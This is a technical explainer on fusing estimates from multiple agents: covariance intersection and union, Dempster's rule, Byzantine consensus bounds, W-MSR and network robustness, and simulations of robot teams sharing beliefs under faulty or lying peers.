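Each improvement is safe only if the assumption behind it holds. Ajgl and Straka (2024) note in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* that inverse covariance intersection can lose its guarantee if the input variances are overestimates, if agents reuse estimates, or if the estimated quantity changes over time. This is a serious limitation because engineers routinely overestimate variances for safety, and tracked objects such as pedestrians move.

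Some kinds of partial knowledge don't help. Ajgl and Straka assumed that both errors contain the same unknown noise and that each also has its own independent noise. The best guaranteed variance was no smaller than with ordinary covariance intersection, a result they call disappointing.

Knowing the size of a common error is more useful. For example, two trackers following the same pedestrian must both allow for the same unpredictable changes of direction. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) extends the split method to use this knowledge, and proves that the extended version gives the best possible bound for two estimates of this kind.

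### Estimates that cannot both be right

All of these rules assume that every input is sound. Suppose an agent estimates that a pedestrian is 0 metres along the road and a peer reports 10 metres, each with a variance of 1 square metre. A typical error is then 1 metre, so at least one estimate is almost certainly wrong. The agent could combine the two estimates in three ways.

| Rule | Estimate | Variance | Distance from each report, in standard deviations |
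|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion assuming independence | 5 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Covariance intersection (ω = ½) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Covariance union | 5 | 26 | 0.98 |

The first two rules give an estimate that places the pedestrian, with high confidence, at a spot where neither agent saw anyone. Their variance formulas contain only A, B and ω, so the result would be the same if both agents had reported 5, and it doesn't show that they disagreed.

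*Covariance union* accounts for the gap between the estimates. It assumes that at least one of the two is sound, but not which one, and gives a result that is conservative in either case. If the first estimate is sound, moving it from 0 to u adds u² to its average squared error, so the variance must be at least 1 + u². If the second is sound, the variance must be at least 1 + (10 − u)². The smallest variance that meets both conditions is 1 + 25 = 26, at u = 5.

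In two dimensions, the uncertainty grows only in the direction of the disagreement. Bochardt and Uhlmann combine estimates at (0, 0) and (4, 4), each with variance 1 in every direction. Their union is centered at (2, 2) and has a variance of 9 along the line between the two points and still 1 at right angles to it.

They also found a gap in the reasoning, since adding u² is correct only if the size of the move is unrelated to the estimate's own error. Their more general version of the union drops this condition. In the example of 0 and 10, it gives a variance of 36, or a standard deviation of 6, so the range from −1 to 11 exactly covers both original estimates with their margins of one standard deviation. They proved that, in any number of dimensions, the general union is the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the inputs' ellipsoids.

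A variance as large as 26 leaves the agent open to correction. If a third, independent report puts the pedestrian at 0 with variance 1, the agent that used covariance union moves its estimate from 5 to 0.2, while the agent that assumed independence moves only to 3.3 and becomes more confident. Still, an estimate of 5 is poor guidance for a car that has to act before the third report arrives. Keeping "0 or 10" as separate possibilities would be better if the car has the computing power.

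### The statistical distance gate

An agent can also reject one of the estimates. The classical test divides the squared gap between them by the sum of their variances, which gives the squared *Mahalanobis distance*. Here it is 10² / (1 + 1) = 50. If both estimates are sound and independent, with normally distributed errors, it is below 3.84 in 95% of cases. The test therefore rejects this pair, and with these variances it would reject any gap above 2.8 metres.

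The threshold is a matter of choice. At 3.84, an agent that receives ten sound reports a second, with independent errors, will reject one every two seconds on average. A higher threshold rejects fewer sound reports but lets more errors through. Bochardt and Uhlmann stress that this kind of choice is unavoidable, because a fault can look exactly like a rare but legitimate error.

A more basic difficulty is that the distance is 50 whichever estimate is wrong. The test detects the conflict but gives the agent no reason to prefer its own estimate. An agent that always keeps its own will be right when the peer is faulty, but when its own sensor is faulty, it will reject reports that could correct it for as long as the fault lasts. Other gates compare how uncertain the two beliefs are, discard the most extreme values, or learn from data what to admit, and they can also exclude a true report.

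*A Method for Dealing with Assignment Ambiguity* (Julier, Uhlmann and Nicholson) compared rejection with covariance union in a 2004 simulation. A vehicle drove between buildings and found its position from landmarks that it could not tell apart, so each measurement had several possible interpretations, at most one of them correct. Over 50 runs, a filter that used covariance union lost track of the vehicle's position 7 times, one that always chose the closest match lost it 13 times, and one that ignored every ambiguous measurement lost it 18 times. The test is small and involved no deception, but it shows that throwing away doubtful information isn't automatically the cautious option.

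### Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule

Some disagreements are about categories that have no midpoint, such as whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Dempster–Shafer theory is one way to combine such reports. Each source distributes a total belief of 1 over the possibilities, and can assign some of it to a group of them ("pedestrian or cyclist") or to all of them together, which means "don't know". *Dempster's rule* multiplies each belief of one source by each belief of the other and assigns the product to the possibilities that both beliefs include. If there are none, the rule discards the product. It then scales up the remaining products so that they total 1. Like multiplying likelihood ratios, the rule requires independent sources, so it is just as vulnerable to double counting.

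Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected to the scaling in Dempster's rule. In his best-known example, two doctors examine the same patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the tumour up to 100%, even though both doctors think it very unlikely.

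Defenders of the rule, such as Rolf Haenni, reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only explanation left, and Bayes' theorem with equal starting probabilities gives the same result. That result depends heavily on the zeros. If each doctor gives the other's diagnosis 1% instead, and their own 98%, the probability of a tumour falls from 100% to 0.5%.

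Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory from Dempster's work, had already proposed *discounting* sources that may be unreliable. The agent scales down all of a source's beliefs and assigns the remainder to "don't know", so the discount works as a trust score. A modest discount is enough to remove the paradox. With a 10% discount for each doctor, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and a tumour 1%, and leaves 5% undecided.

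Other researchers changed the rule. Ronald Yager's version assigns the whole conflict to "don't know", which leaves 99.99% of the belief undecided. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assign each conflicting product to the two possibilities jointly, which puts 98% on "meningitis or concussion". Their rule is the closest counterpart to covariance union, since it preserves both reports and their disagreement.

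Haenni's reply is logically correct, but it does not help an agent whose peers send badly chosen numbers. For example, a classifier may well assign zero probability to a kind of object it has never seen. The agent should at least record how much conflict the rule discarded, because a figure of 99.99% is a clear warning that is not visible in the final answer of 100%.

### Peers that understate their uncertainty

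Every calculation so far has assumed that the peer's stated variance is correct. Suppose the agent's estimate is 0 with variance 1, and a peer reports 1.9 with a stated variance of 0.01. The peer's true variance is 100, and its report is close to the agent's estimate by luck or by design. The squared distance is 3.6, so the report passes the gate. Fusion assuming independence gives 1.88, and covariance intersection gives 1.9, the peer's value, because it selects the estimate with the smaller stated variance. The agent's own next reading, with variance 1, gets a weight of about 1% under the first rule and none under the second.

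Covariance union would still give a conservative estimate here, because the agent's own estimate is sound. But an agent normally uses covariance union only after detecting a conflict, and the gate has detected none. If the agent's own estimate and all those it receives understate their errors, the union isn't guaranteed to be conservative either.

A peer can cause this without being dishonest. The two robots that exchanged estimates ten times would sincerely report a variance of 0.001. Even a neighbour that used covariance intersection would then prefer their estimate to its own and pass on the false precision. Trumpf and colleagues describe such a rule as *preserving* conservativeness because it cannot restore conservativeness that an earlier agent has lost.

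The agent could inflate every variance it receives, but it would then give too little weight to reports from peers that state their variances correctly. To identify those peers, it has to compare each peer's past reports with what later proved to be true.

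## Theory of fault tolerance: limits on what lying peers can do

Checking a peer's past reports takes time, and a dishonest peer can behave well until it gains from lying. A group may therefore need to limit the harm done by liars it has not identified. Computer scientists and control engineers have studied how far this is possible since about 1980. Their guarantees hold only up to a stated number of liars, but they cover anything those liars do, even if the liars know the whole network and work together.

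### How one agent can steer a group

In *linear consensus*, also called the DeGroot rule, each agent starts with a value, such as an estimate of a distance. In every round it replaces that value with a weighted average of its own value and those of its *neighbours*, the peers it hears from directly. If the network is connected and every agent follows the rule, all the values converge on a weighted average of the starting values.

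Suppose that four robots can all hear each other and weight every value equally. Three start at 20, and the fourth reports 90 in every round. After one round, the three are at (3 × 20 + 90) / 4 = 37.5. Their distance from 90 shrinks by a quarter each round, so after ten rounds they are at about 86. If the fourth robot reported 9,000 instead, they would converge to that. A larger group would also converge to the fourth robot's value, but more slowly. With 100 honest robots, the distance halves about every 70 rounds.

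Control engineers call an agent that never updates *stubborn*. Such an agent doesn't have to be dishonest, since a robot with a frozen program would have the same effect.

An agent can also lie about its starting value and then follow the rule exactly, as Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) point out in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*. If ten honest robots start at 20 and an eleventh falsely claims to start at 90, averaging with equal weights brings the group to 26.4. No algorithm can detect this lie from the messages alone, because an honest robot that had measured 90 would have sent the same messages. So no algorithm can guarantee that the group reaches the true average of the agents' measurements.

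### The Byzantine bounds

The classical results concern exact agreement among honest agents when some of the others are Byzantine. As Pirani and colleagues summarise them, the honest agents can always agree if and only if a network with F Byzantine agents has at least 3F + 1 agents in total and a *connectivity* of at least 2F + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two.

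The first condition means that three agents cannot tolerate one liar. Suppose a leader tells two followers, B and C, to go or to stop. Honest followers must both do the same thing, and they must obey an honest leader. B hears "go" from the leader, but C tells B that the leader said "stop". There are two possible explanations:

- The leader is honest and C is lying. B must then go.
- The leader is lying and told C something different. B has received exactly the same messages as before, so it goes here too. But C has heard "stop" from the leader and "go" from B, and the same reasoning makes C stop.

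In the second case, two honest followers do different things. More messages would not help, because the liar can keep sending whatever an honest agent would have sent in the other case. Adding a third follower solves the problem. The followers tell each other what they heard and go with the majority. If the leader lies, all three followers are honest and compare the same three reports. If one follower lies, each of the other two still has two true reports against one false one.

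The second condition applies when messages pass through other agents. With F liars, an agent then needs 2F + 1 routes that share no relay, so that the honest routes outnumber the others. For example, if a value arrives by only two such routes and one relay changes it, the agent receives two values and can't tell which is right. With a third route, it can accept the value that two routes agree on.

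The leader in the example could deceive the followers only by telling them different things. It can do this when each message goes to one recipient, but not when everyone hears the same radio broadcast. Researchers call an agent *malicious* rather than Byzantine if it may lie but must tell all its neighbours the same lie. Against malicious agents, only the connectivity condition still applies.

The algorithms that achieve these bounds require each agent to know the layout of the whole network and do a lot of computation to work out which peers could be lying. This is impractical for a large group of moving robots.

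### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a much simpler method, which needs no map and makes no attempt to identify the liars. Its name is *Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced*, or W-MSR. The designer chooses a number F, the most liars that any agent should have to tolerate among its neighbours. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

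1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose F = 1, an agent's own value is 20, and its neighbours report 19, 21, 22 and 90. The agent discards 90, the highest of the three values above its own, and 19, the only value below. It then averages 20, 21 and 22 to get 21. Averaging all five values would have given 34.4.

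If the fourth neighbour had reported 21.5 instead of 90, the agent would have kept that value and discarded 22, and the result would have been 20.8. A report of −50 would have given 20. No report from this neighbour can move the result outside the range from 20 to 21. The agent keeps a liar's value only if it has discarded F others at least as extreme. There are at most F liars, and one of them sent the value that was kept, so at least one of the discarded values came from an honest agent. Every value the agent uses therefore lies within the range of honest values, and the honest agents never leave the range in which they started.

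Researchers have since adapted the idea of filtering peers to language models, in Self-Anchored Consensus, and to vehicles that share perception, in consensus sampling.

### A well-connected network that fails

Agents can stay within the honest range and still fail to agree. Suppose eight robots form two groups of four. Each robot is linked to the other three in its group and to one partner in the other group. The network's connectivity is four, more than the three that the classical condition requires for one liar. One group starts at 20 and the other at 30, and all eight robots use W-MSR with F = 1. Each robot receives its own value from three neighbours and a different value from the fourth. It discards the different value and keeps its own, so the two groups never agree, even though no robot is lying.

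Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) use this kind of network in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* to show that high connectivity is not enough. With two groups of 50, the connectivity would be 50, but the robots would still be stuck because no single robot has enough links to the other group, even though there are plenty between the groups overall.

W-MSR relies on a property called *r-robustness*. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The eight-robot network is only 1-robust. W-MSR works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, because an agent with 2F + 1 outside neighbours keeps at least one honest value from outside even if F of those neighbours lie and it discards another F values as extreme.

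In a less robust network, the only agents with enough neighbours outside their own group may be liars, which can stop two groups from agreeing by never changing their values. A designer can prevent this by making the network more robust, or by making sure enough agents have enough outside neighbours. The second remedy is called *(r,s)-robustness*. It requires that, for any two separate groups, either every agent in one of them has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s agents across the two groups have that many. If s is F + 1, at least one of those s agents is honest.

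Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, and Pirani and colleagues set out what these properties guarantee.

| Liars | Network property | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to F among each agent's neighbours, Byzantine | (2F + 1)-robust | Sufficient |
| Up to F in total, Byzantine | (2F + 1)-robust | Sufficient |
| Up to F in total, malicious | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |

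A network may still work without meeting a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. But the first condition can't be relaxed in general, because for every F there is a 2F-robust network in which W-MSR fails.

### Building robust networks

Zhang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network is robust enough is coNP-complete, which means that probably no efficient method works for every network. They also found that deadlocks like the one above are unusual. If links form at random, a large network becomes r-robust at the same density of links at which it becomes r-connected. For 1,000 agents and r = 3, their formula gives about 11 links per agent. However, robots usually communicate with whichever robots are nearby, so their links are far from random.

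It is often easier to build a network that is guaranteed to be robust. In *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022) divided an area into territories, each containing the points closest to one robot, and linked the robots whose territories touch. They proved that this network is (2,2)-robust, so it tolerates one malicious robot. If each robot is also linked to its neighbours' neighbours, the network tolerates two in total. Many methods for exploring or covering an area already use such territories, so robots running them would need few or no extra links.

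Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, worked out the fewest links a network needs to be as robust as its size allows. For an odd number of agents, they form a core of slightly more than half the agents, all linked to each other, and then link each remaining agent to all but one of the core. With nine agents, the core has six members, and each of the other three has links to five of them. This takes 30 links instead of the 36 needed to link every pair.

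| Agents | All possible links | Fewest links for maximum r-robustness | Fewest links to tolerate the most malicious agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 30 (2 liars per neighbourhood) | 36 (4 liars in total) |
| 30 | 435 | 323 (7 liars per neighbourhood) | 428 (14 liars in total) |
| 300 | 44,850 | 33,601 (74 liars per neighbourhood) | 44,775 (149 liars in total) |

The saving is about a quarter in larger networks if r-robustness is enough, but almost nothing if the aim is to tolerate as many malicious agents as possible. These minimal networks also have no spare links. In a simulation with nine agents, two Byzantine agents sent 100 to some neighbours and −100 to others. The honest agents agreed when all 30 links were working, but not after Lee and Panagou removed one link.

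Real radio links fail often, so a network this sparse would be fragile. A designer who needs to tolerate only one or two liars in a large group has room to add some spare links. Pirani and colleagues describe work showing that honest agents can agree even if the network is not robust at every moment, as long as the links that exist at some point during each fixed period together form a (2F + 1)-robust network.

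### What the guarantee assumes

W-MSR guarantees a result within the range of honest starting values, but that result may still be wrong. If every honest robot has the same sensor error, the value they agree on will have that error too. LeBlanc and colleagues consider the guarantee reasonable when any value in the honest range is acceptable, for example when working sensors give similar readings.

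A liar can still shift the result within that range. Suppose four honest robots start at 17, 19, 20 and 24, a fifth always reports the same false value, and all five can hear each other. The honest average is 20. With F = 1 and equal weights, the honest robots settle at 21 if the liar reports 100, and at 18.7 if it reports −100. The liar's influence could matter much more if the honest estimates were as far apart as 0 and 10 metres.

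If robots agree on a map position by applying W-MSR to each coordinate separately, the result is only guaranteed to lie in the rectangle around the honest positions. If the honest robots are at three corners of a rectangle, this guarantee allows a result near the fourth corner, even though no honest robot proposed a position close to it. Other methods keep the result in the area between the honest positions, but each agent then needs more values. To tolerate F liars, it needs 3(F + 1) values in two dimensions and 4(F + 1) in three.

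The designer must also choose F in advance. If F is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and extra links can worsen the result. Saulnier and colleagues simulated 100 robots, two of them stubborn, with F set to 1. With links only between adjacent territories, the honest robots still agreed on a safe value, probably because none of them had both stubborn robots as neighbours. With the additional links, the honest robots converged on the value of one of the stubborn robots.

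If F is too high, agents discard useful information. In the worked example, an agent at 20 with neighbours at 19, 21, 22 and 90 would discard all four values if F were 3, and stay at 20. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) object in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* that the number of links required depends on F even when there are far fewer than F liars.

Counting liars makes sense only if each has a single identity. In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker pretends to be several agents. If the neighbour at 90 appeared under two names, the agent would discard only one of the two reports, and its new value would be 38 instead of 21.

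### The honest outlier

Now suppose the neighbour reporting 90 is honest. The values are temperatures in degrees Celsius, and this neighbour is the only robot next to a fire. The agent still discards its report, even though it is correct and more important than all the others.

The robot next to the fire also abandons its own evidence. If all five robots can hear each other and follow W-MSR, its value falls from 90 to 38 in the first round, then to 25 and 22. The whole group settles at 21. The robot could refuse to update, but its neighbours would then treat it exactly like a stubborn liar.

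No filter that uses only the reported values can solve this problem, because a true report of 90 and a false one look identical. Any such filter that limits what one liar can do must limit a lone honest witness equally. Wardega and colleagues note that a group using W-MSR will respond to a change only if at least F + 1 honest robots observe it independently. Two robots next to the fire would raise the agent's value to 38, but so would one liar with two identities. A higher F protects against more liars but requires more witnesses.

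The robots could estimate the probability that there is a fire instead of averaging temperatures, and respond even when that probability is low, as the car does in the pedestrian example. This could let a single robot that detects a fire get a response, but it could also let a single liar cause false alarms.

### What additional assumptions buy

Some additional assumptions reduce the number of agents or links that a group needs, but only a few of them help the lone witness.

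If agents sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a relay cannot misquote the sender. In the example with two followers, C could no longer invent an order to stop, and if the leader gave contradictory orders, its signatures would prove it. Three agents can then tolerate one liar. Signatures also prevent Sybil attacks if a trusted authority issues the identities. But a signature shows only who sent a message, so an honest 90 and a false 90 can both carry valid signatures. If an attacker steals a robot's key, the others have to count that robot as a liar.

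Trusted agents, which the designer assumes will never fail or lie, reduce the number of links required. In the eight-robot network, suppose one robot in the group at 20 is trusted, so its partner in the other group never discards its value. The partner moves towards 20 and gradually draws its own group along. The deadlock ends with all eight robots at 20. Similarly, the neighbours of a trusted robot next to the fire would not discard its reading. But an attacker who took over a trusted robot could mislead the others as easily as the stubborn robot did under linear consensus.

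Physical evidence can help more, because it lets an agent check a claim instead of comparing it with other claims. In Wardega and colleagues' *Decentralized Blocklist Protocol*, a robot that observes something incompatible with a peer's report sends out a signed accusation, which the others pass on. Liars can also make accusations, so the others know only that the accuser, the accused or both are lying. Each robot picks as many accuser–accused pairs as it can without using any robot twice, and ignores the observations of both members of each pair. Every pair contains at least one liar, so the robot never blocks more honest robots than there are liars.

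With the method of Wardega and colleagues, the designer doesn't have to choose F in advance, and one honest observer is enough to spread new information. The network needs a connectivity of only F + 1. They compare this with a connectivity of 2F + 1 for W-MSR, but the comparison understates their method's advantage because W-MSR needs robustness, not just connectivity.

The protocol can also block honest robots, as the paper's example shows. Seven robots are looking for a target, and two of them report false sightings. Robot 3 sees the real target and accuses both liars. Two others travel to the false locations, find nothing, and each accuse one liar. The pairing blocks both liars, but also robot 3 and one of the travellers. The group then ignores further observations from robot 3, although it can still move towards the target and pass on messages from others.

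To block every liar, the group also needs enough accusers, since each honest robot can be paired with only one liar. The protocol's most important assumption is that honest robots never make a false accusation. If the target moves away before a second robot arrives to check, the second robot will find nothing and may accuse an honest witness. The protocol leaves the rules for making accusations to each application, so the application's designer has to ensure that robots don't mistake stale data or a blocked view for a lie.

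## Simulations of robot teams that share beliefs

The theory so far assumes that agents don't choose what evidence they receive. A mobile robot, however, chooses where to look, and it usually looks where it expects to find something. A false report can therefore change what the robot believes and also lead it away from the places where it would have discovered the error. This effect is difficult to analyse mathematically, but researchers can simulate it thousands of times and compare the robots' beliefs with the truth.

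### Four agents searching a grid

In *The Cost of Consensus*, four simulated agents search a 50-by-50 grid for a stationary target. Each starts in a corner, sees the 25 cells around it, and steps towards the cell it rates most likely to contain the target. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, enough for one agent to inspect at most about 40% of the grid. For the team to succeed, two, three or four agents must reach the target, depending on the condition. The sensors are perfect and no agent lies.

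The researchers compared four protocols:

- No messages: each agent searches alone.
- Best guess: at every step, each agent broadcasts the cell it considers most likely and how uncertain it is.
- Constant belief sharing: at every step, each agent broadcasts its five most likely cells, their probabilities and its uncertainty.
- Gated belief sharing: the messages have the same content, but an agent sends one only when its uncertainty has changed enough.

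They combined these with three rates of message loss, three delays and the three success criteria. This made 108 conditions, and they ran 1,000 episodes of each.

*Entropy* measures an agent's uncertainty. It is zero when the agent is sure of one cell and 7.8 nats (a unit of information) when all 2,500 cells seem equally likely. Under *inverse-entropy weighting*, a receiver weights each sender by one divided by the sender's entropy, scales the weights to add up to one, and adds the weighted probabilities to its own. No sender can have a weight above 0.8. If one peer has an entropy of 0.5 nats and two others have 7.5, the formula gives the confident peer a weight of 0.88, which the cap reduces to 0.8.

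The cap limits the effect of each message but not the cumulative effect of repetition. Suppose a nearly certain peer names the same cell at every step while the other peers are still undecided. The receiver counts the same opinion again with each message. If it initially gave that cell no chance, it will put the probability at 44% after one message, 69% after two and 95% after five, unless its own observations change the estimate. The researchers took the idea for these weights from covariance intersection but acknowledge that its guarantees don't carry over.

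*Entropy-delta gating* reduces the repetition. An agent broadcasts only if its entropy has changed by at least 0.20 nats since its last message, so an agent with nothing new to report mostly stays silent. When an agent finds the target, its certainty rises sharply, so it broadcasts at once and its message gets a high weight.

The table shows how episodes ended when two agents had to reach the target, as shares of all episodes.

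| Protocol | Success | Failure with agents in agreement | Failure without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 40.4% | 0% | 59.6% |
| Best guess | 38.8% | 58.9% | 2.3% |
| Constant belief sharing | 63.9% | 35.7% | 0.4% |
| Gated belief sharing | 73.4% | 1.6% | 25.0% |

Sharing best guesses was no better than not communicating here, although it helped greatly when all four agents had to arrive (38.5% against 1.6%). Gating gave the highest success rate with over 98% fewer messages than constant sharing. Successful teams took slightly longer with gating, averaging 94 steps instead of 86.

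### Agreement on a wrong belief

The researchers call failure in agreement *malignant epistemic herding*. It resembles a cascade, except that the agents exchange beliefs instead of watching each other's choices. Their main result is that gating reduced the herding rate from 99.0% to 6.2%. These are shares of failed episodes, and the corresponding shares of all episodes are about 36% and 1.6%. (The appendix lists the smaller figures but labels them as shares of failures.)

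Gating raised success by only about ten percentage points, so its main effect was to change how teams failed. A quarter of the gated episodes still failed, but the agents in them did not closely agree. That is better than herding, because agents with different beliefs search different places, and an operator can tell from their disagreement that something is wrong.

Any strong shared belief in a wrong cell must come from fusion, because the sensors give no false alarms and an agent's own observations can only rule out cells or reveal the target. The agents start with slightly different random beliefs to break ties, and constant sharing can amplify a small accidental preference. One agent broadcasts it and the others move towards it. The entropy of their beliefs falls, which gives their own messages more weight, and the first agent receives its own preference back as apparent confirmation.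 All four then head for the same place, so the team covers less ground.

Random message loss did not break this loop. In the worst network, about three quarters of messages were lost when all four agents transmitted at once. Agents that shared constantly still succeeded about 64% of the time, and nearly all their failures were due to herding. Most of the messages were unnecessary. When three agents had to reach the target, a gate with a threshold of only 0.05 nats cut the number of messages from about 1,600 per episode to 51, and success barely changed (63% and 62%). Success was highest, at 76%, with a threshold of 0.35, but the researchers chose 0.20 because it produced the least herding.

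The amount of herding depends heavily on how it is defined. The researchers measure agreement by the average *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between pairs of agents, which is 0 for identical beliefs and 0.693 nats for beliefs with nothing in common. They define herding as a failed episode with a divergence below 0.2 nats, which they describe as about 14% of the maximum. But 0.2 is 29% of 0.693. The appendix gives the threshold as 0.1, which is about 14%.

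The choice of threshold makes little difference for constant sharing, because its failed teams typically ended below 0.01 nats, but it matters a great deal for gating. With a perfect network, the divergence at the end of gated episodes averaged 0.044 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.070, and 29% of those episodes failed. The failed episodes therefore averaged at most 0.15 nats, and at least 40% of them ended below 0.2, so the figure of 6.2% is possible only with the threshold of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, gating would have reduced herding from 99% of failures to somewhere above 40%.

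Under this definition, shared ignorance can also count as herding. Four agents that all considered every cell about equally likely would agree closely, and if they ran out of time, the episode would count as herding even though none of them believed anything false. The researchers noticed a similar effect on larger grids, where agents that never communicated seemed to agree because none of them had visited most of the cells. A better definition would also require the agents to be confident in a wrong cell.

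Entropy-delta gating offers little protection against lies, and the simulations did not include them. The gate operates at the sender, so a dishonest agent can ignore it. Such an agent can also claim an entropy near zero to receive the maximum weight.

Abdelnaby and Leahy (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication*, restrict when agents merge beliefs instead of when they send information. Their agents meet at random times and have noisy sensors, with a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the target. When agents meet, they merge their beliefs only if the team's average entropy has fallen below a threshold. Until then, each searches on its own. Over 103,680 trials, the best version gave the target's true cell an average probability of 0.300, 59% more than when agents averaged their beliefs at every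 meeting. That version also changes how agents choose routes once they are confident, so the entropy threshold doesn't explain the whole gain.

In some configurations, this version outperformed a team that pooled every observation at every step, perhaps because agents with identical beliefs tend to search the same places. But the gate can also prevent the team from using a discovery made by only one agent. If one of four agents is certain and the other three know nothing, the average entropy is 75% of the maximum, so the team will not merge the discovery if the threshold is below that. Entropy also measures only how sure an agent is. Abdelnaby and Leahy note that a belief concentrated on the wrong cell can have the same entropy as one concentrated on the right cell.

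### Judging peers with hindsight

In Husain and Kaiser's simulations, each robot broadcasts a single estimate of where a goal is, with no indication of how certain it is, so the other robots have to judge its reliability from past messages. Husain and Kaiser's method, DGF-Asym, has one rule for how far a robot should trust itself and another for how far it should trust each peer.

A robot sets its self-weight according to its influence. If a peer's new estimate is closer than its previous one to what the robot last broadcast, the robot records the difference in metres. Every 25 seconds, it compares the total with its recent average and raises or lowers its self-weight by 0.01 for each metre of difference, up to 0.1 at a time. This rule follows a model in which people become more confident when others adopt their opinions. It works only if robots tend to follow whichever robot is right.

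As mentioned earlier, a robot judges each peer by what that peer reported ten seconds ago. The usefulness score turns this into a number:

The measure is the distance between the robot's own estimate 10 seconds ago and its estimate now, minus the distance between the peer's estimate 10 seconds ago and the robot's estimate now. It is positive when the peer's earlier estimate was closer to the robot's current estimate than the robot's own earlier estimate was.

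A score of 0 gives the peer a weight of 1, a score of +2 metres gives it 4.5, and a score of −2 gives it 0.15. The weight is always below 10.

Husain and Kaiser tested this in ARGoS, a simulator that models the physics of robots. Teams of five or ten robots had to find a goal in an arena 50 metres square, and the goal moved after each 500-second episode. Robots that could not see the goal received random readings, like the faulty ones. The table compares four methods with five robots, one of them faulty. AOL-C and AOL-1P are versions of an earlier method in which robots learn their fusion weights as they go.

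| | DGF-Asym | Same method with equal peer weights | AOL-C | AOL-1P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median final error of the group's average (metres) | 1.16 | 4.39 | 4.93 | 5.26 |
| Episodes in which the error stayed low for 1 second | 85% | 42.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Episodes in which the error stayed low for 10 seconds | 82.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Median time until the error stayed low for 1 second, in successful episodes | 349 s | 350 s | 148 s | 102 s |

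"Low" means below the method's own typical error without faults, so a less accurate method has an easier threshold to meet. The final errors are a fairer comparison, and DGF-Asym's are clearly lower. But its slowness is a serious drawback, because a team that takes 349 seconds to find a goal has only about 150 seconds left before the goal moves.

The advantage over AOL also depended on few robots being faulty. With 40% or 60% of the robots faulty, the AOL methods were more accurate, particularly in teams of ten. This may be partly because the team split up. In preliminary runs, the working robots stayed close to the goal while the faulty ones drifted away, which raised the team's average error.

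### When the group is already wrong

The usefulness score can give extra weight to peers that made an error before the robot did. Suppose the goal is at 0 metres. Ten seconds ago, the robot and an honest peer both placed it there, and a faulty peer placed it at 10. If the robot's estimate has since moved to 4, the faulty peer scores 4 − 6 = −2 and gets a weight of 0.15. If the estimate has moved to 6, the faulty peer scores 6 − 4 = +2 and gets a weight of 4.5, while the honest peer gets 1. The robot starts to reward the faulty peer once its own estimate has moved more than halfway towards that peer's, and the extra weight pulls the estimate further.

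One faulty peer among four would rarely move a robot that far, but several peers with the same error could, especially if the robot's self-weight is low. The faulty peers would also see the robot moving towards them and become more confident in themselves. The experiment doesn't test shared errors, because each faulty sensor returns its own random locations, which seldom push the robot in the same direction. It also doesn't test newcomers. A new peer starts with a usefulness score of 1, which gives it a weight of 2.3, more than twice that of a peer with a neutral record. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly changing its identity.

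Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* that a whole group can reject the truth in a similar way. Their robots estimate what share of a floor is white, and the correct answer is 25%. They first tested an older filter that accepts a report only if it is within 10 percentage points of the group's current average. When Byzantine robots, which always reported 0%, joined a healthy group one at a time, the filter excluded them and the estimate stayed correct. When half the group was Byzantine from the start, the average fell towards 0%, and the filter then rejected honest newcomers because their reports of about 25% were too far from it.

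The filter also failed against a slightly more sophisticated attack. Because the filter's threshold was public, a Byzantine robot could report a value 9 points below the current average, which was close enough to be accepted. Once the average had fallen, the robot could report 9 points below the new one.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the filter with a vote. Each robot lists the peers it suspects, using criteria that the others can't see, and the group expels any robot on at least half of the lists. The robots keep the votes in a shared record that no single robot can alter. Newcomers must contribute a certain number of valid estimates before they can vote. In one experiment, Byzantine robots repeatedly joined a healthy group of twelve, and two more arrived for every robot expelled. The Byzantine share peaked at 80% when newcomers had to contribute ten estimates and at 100% when they needed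 only one. During the last 15 minutes, when no new Byzantine robots arrived, the share fell below a third with the ten-estimate requirement but remained high with the one-estimate requirement.

A vote still depends on how robots choose their suspects. In these simulations, they mainly suspected three or more peers with nearly identical estimates, which is a sign of collusion. But honest robots also report nearly identical estimates once they converge on the right answer, so the group sometimes expelled them.

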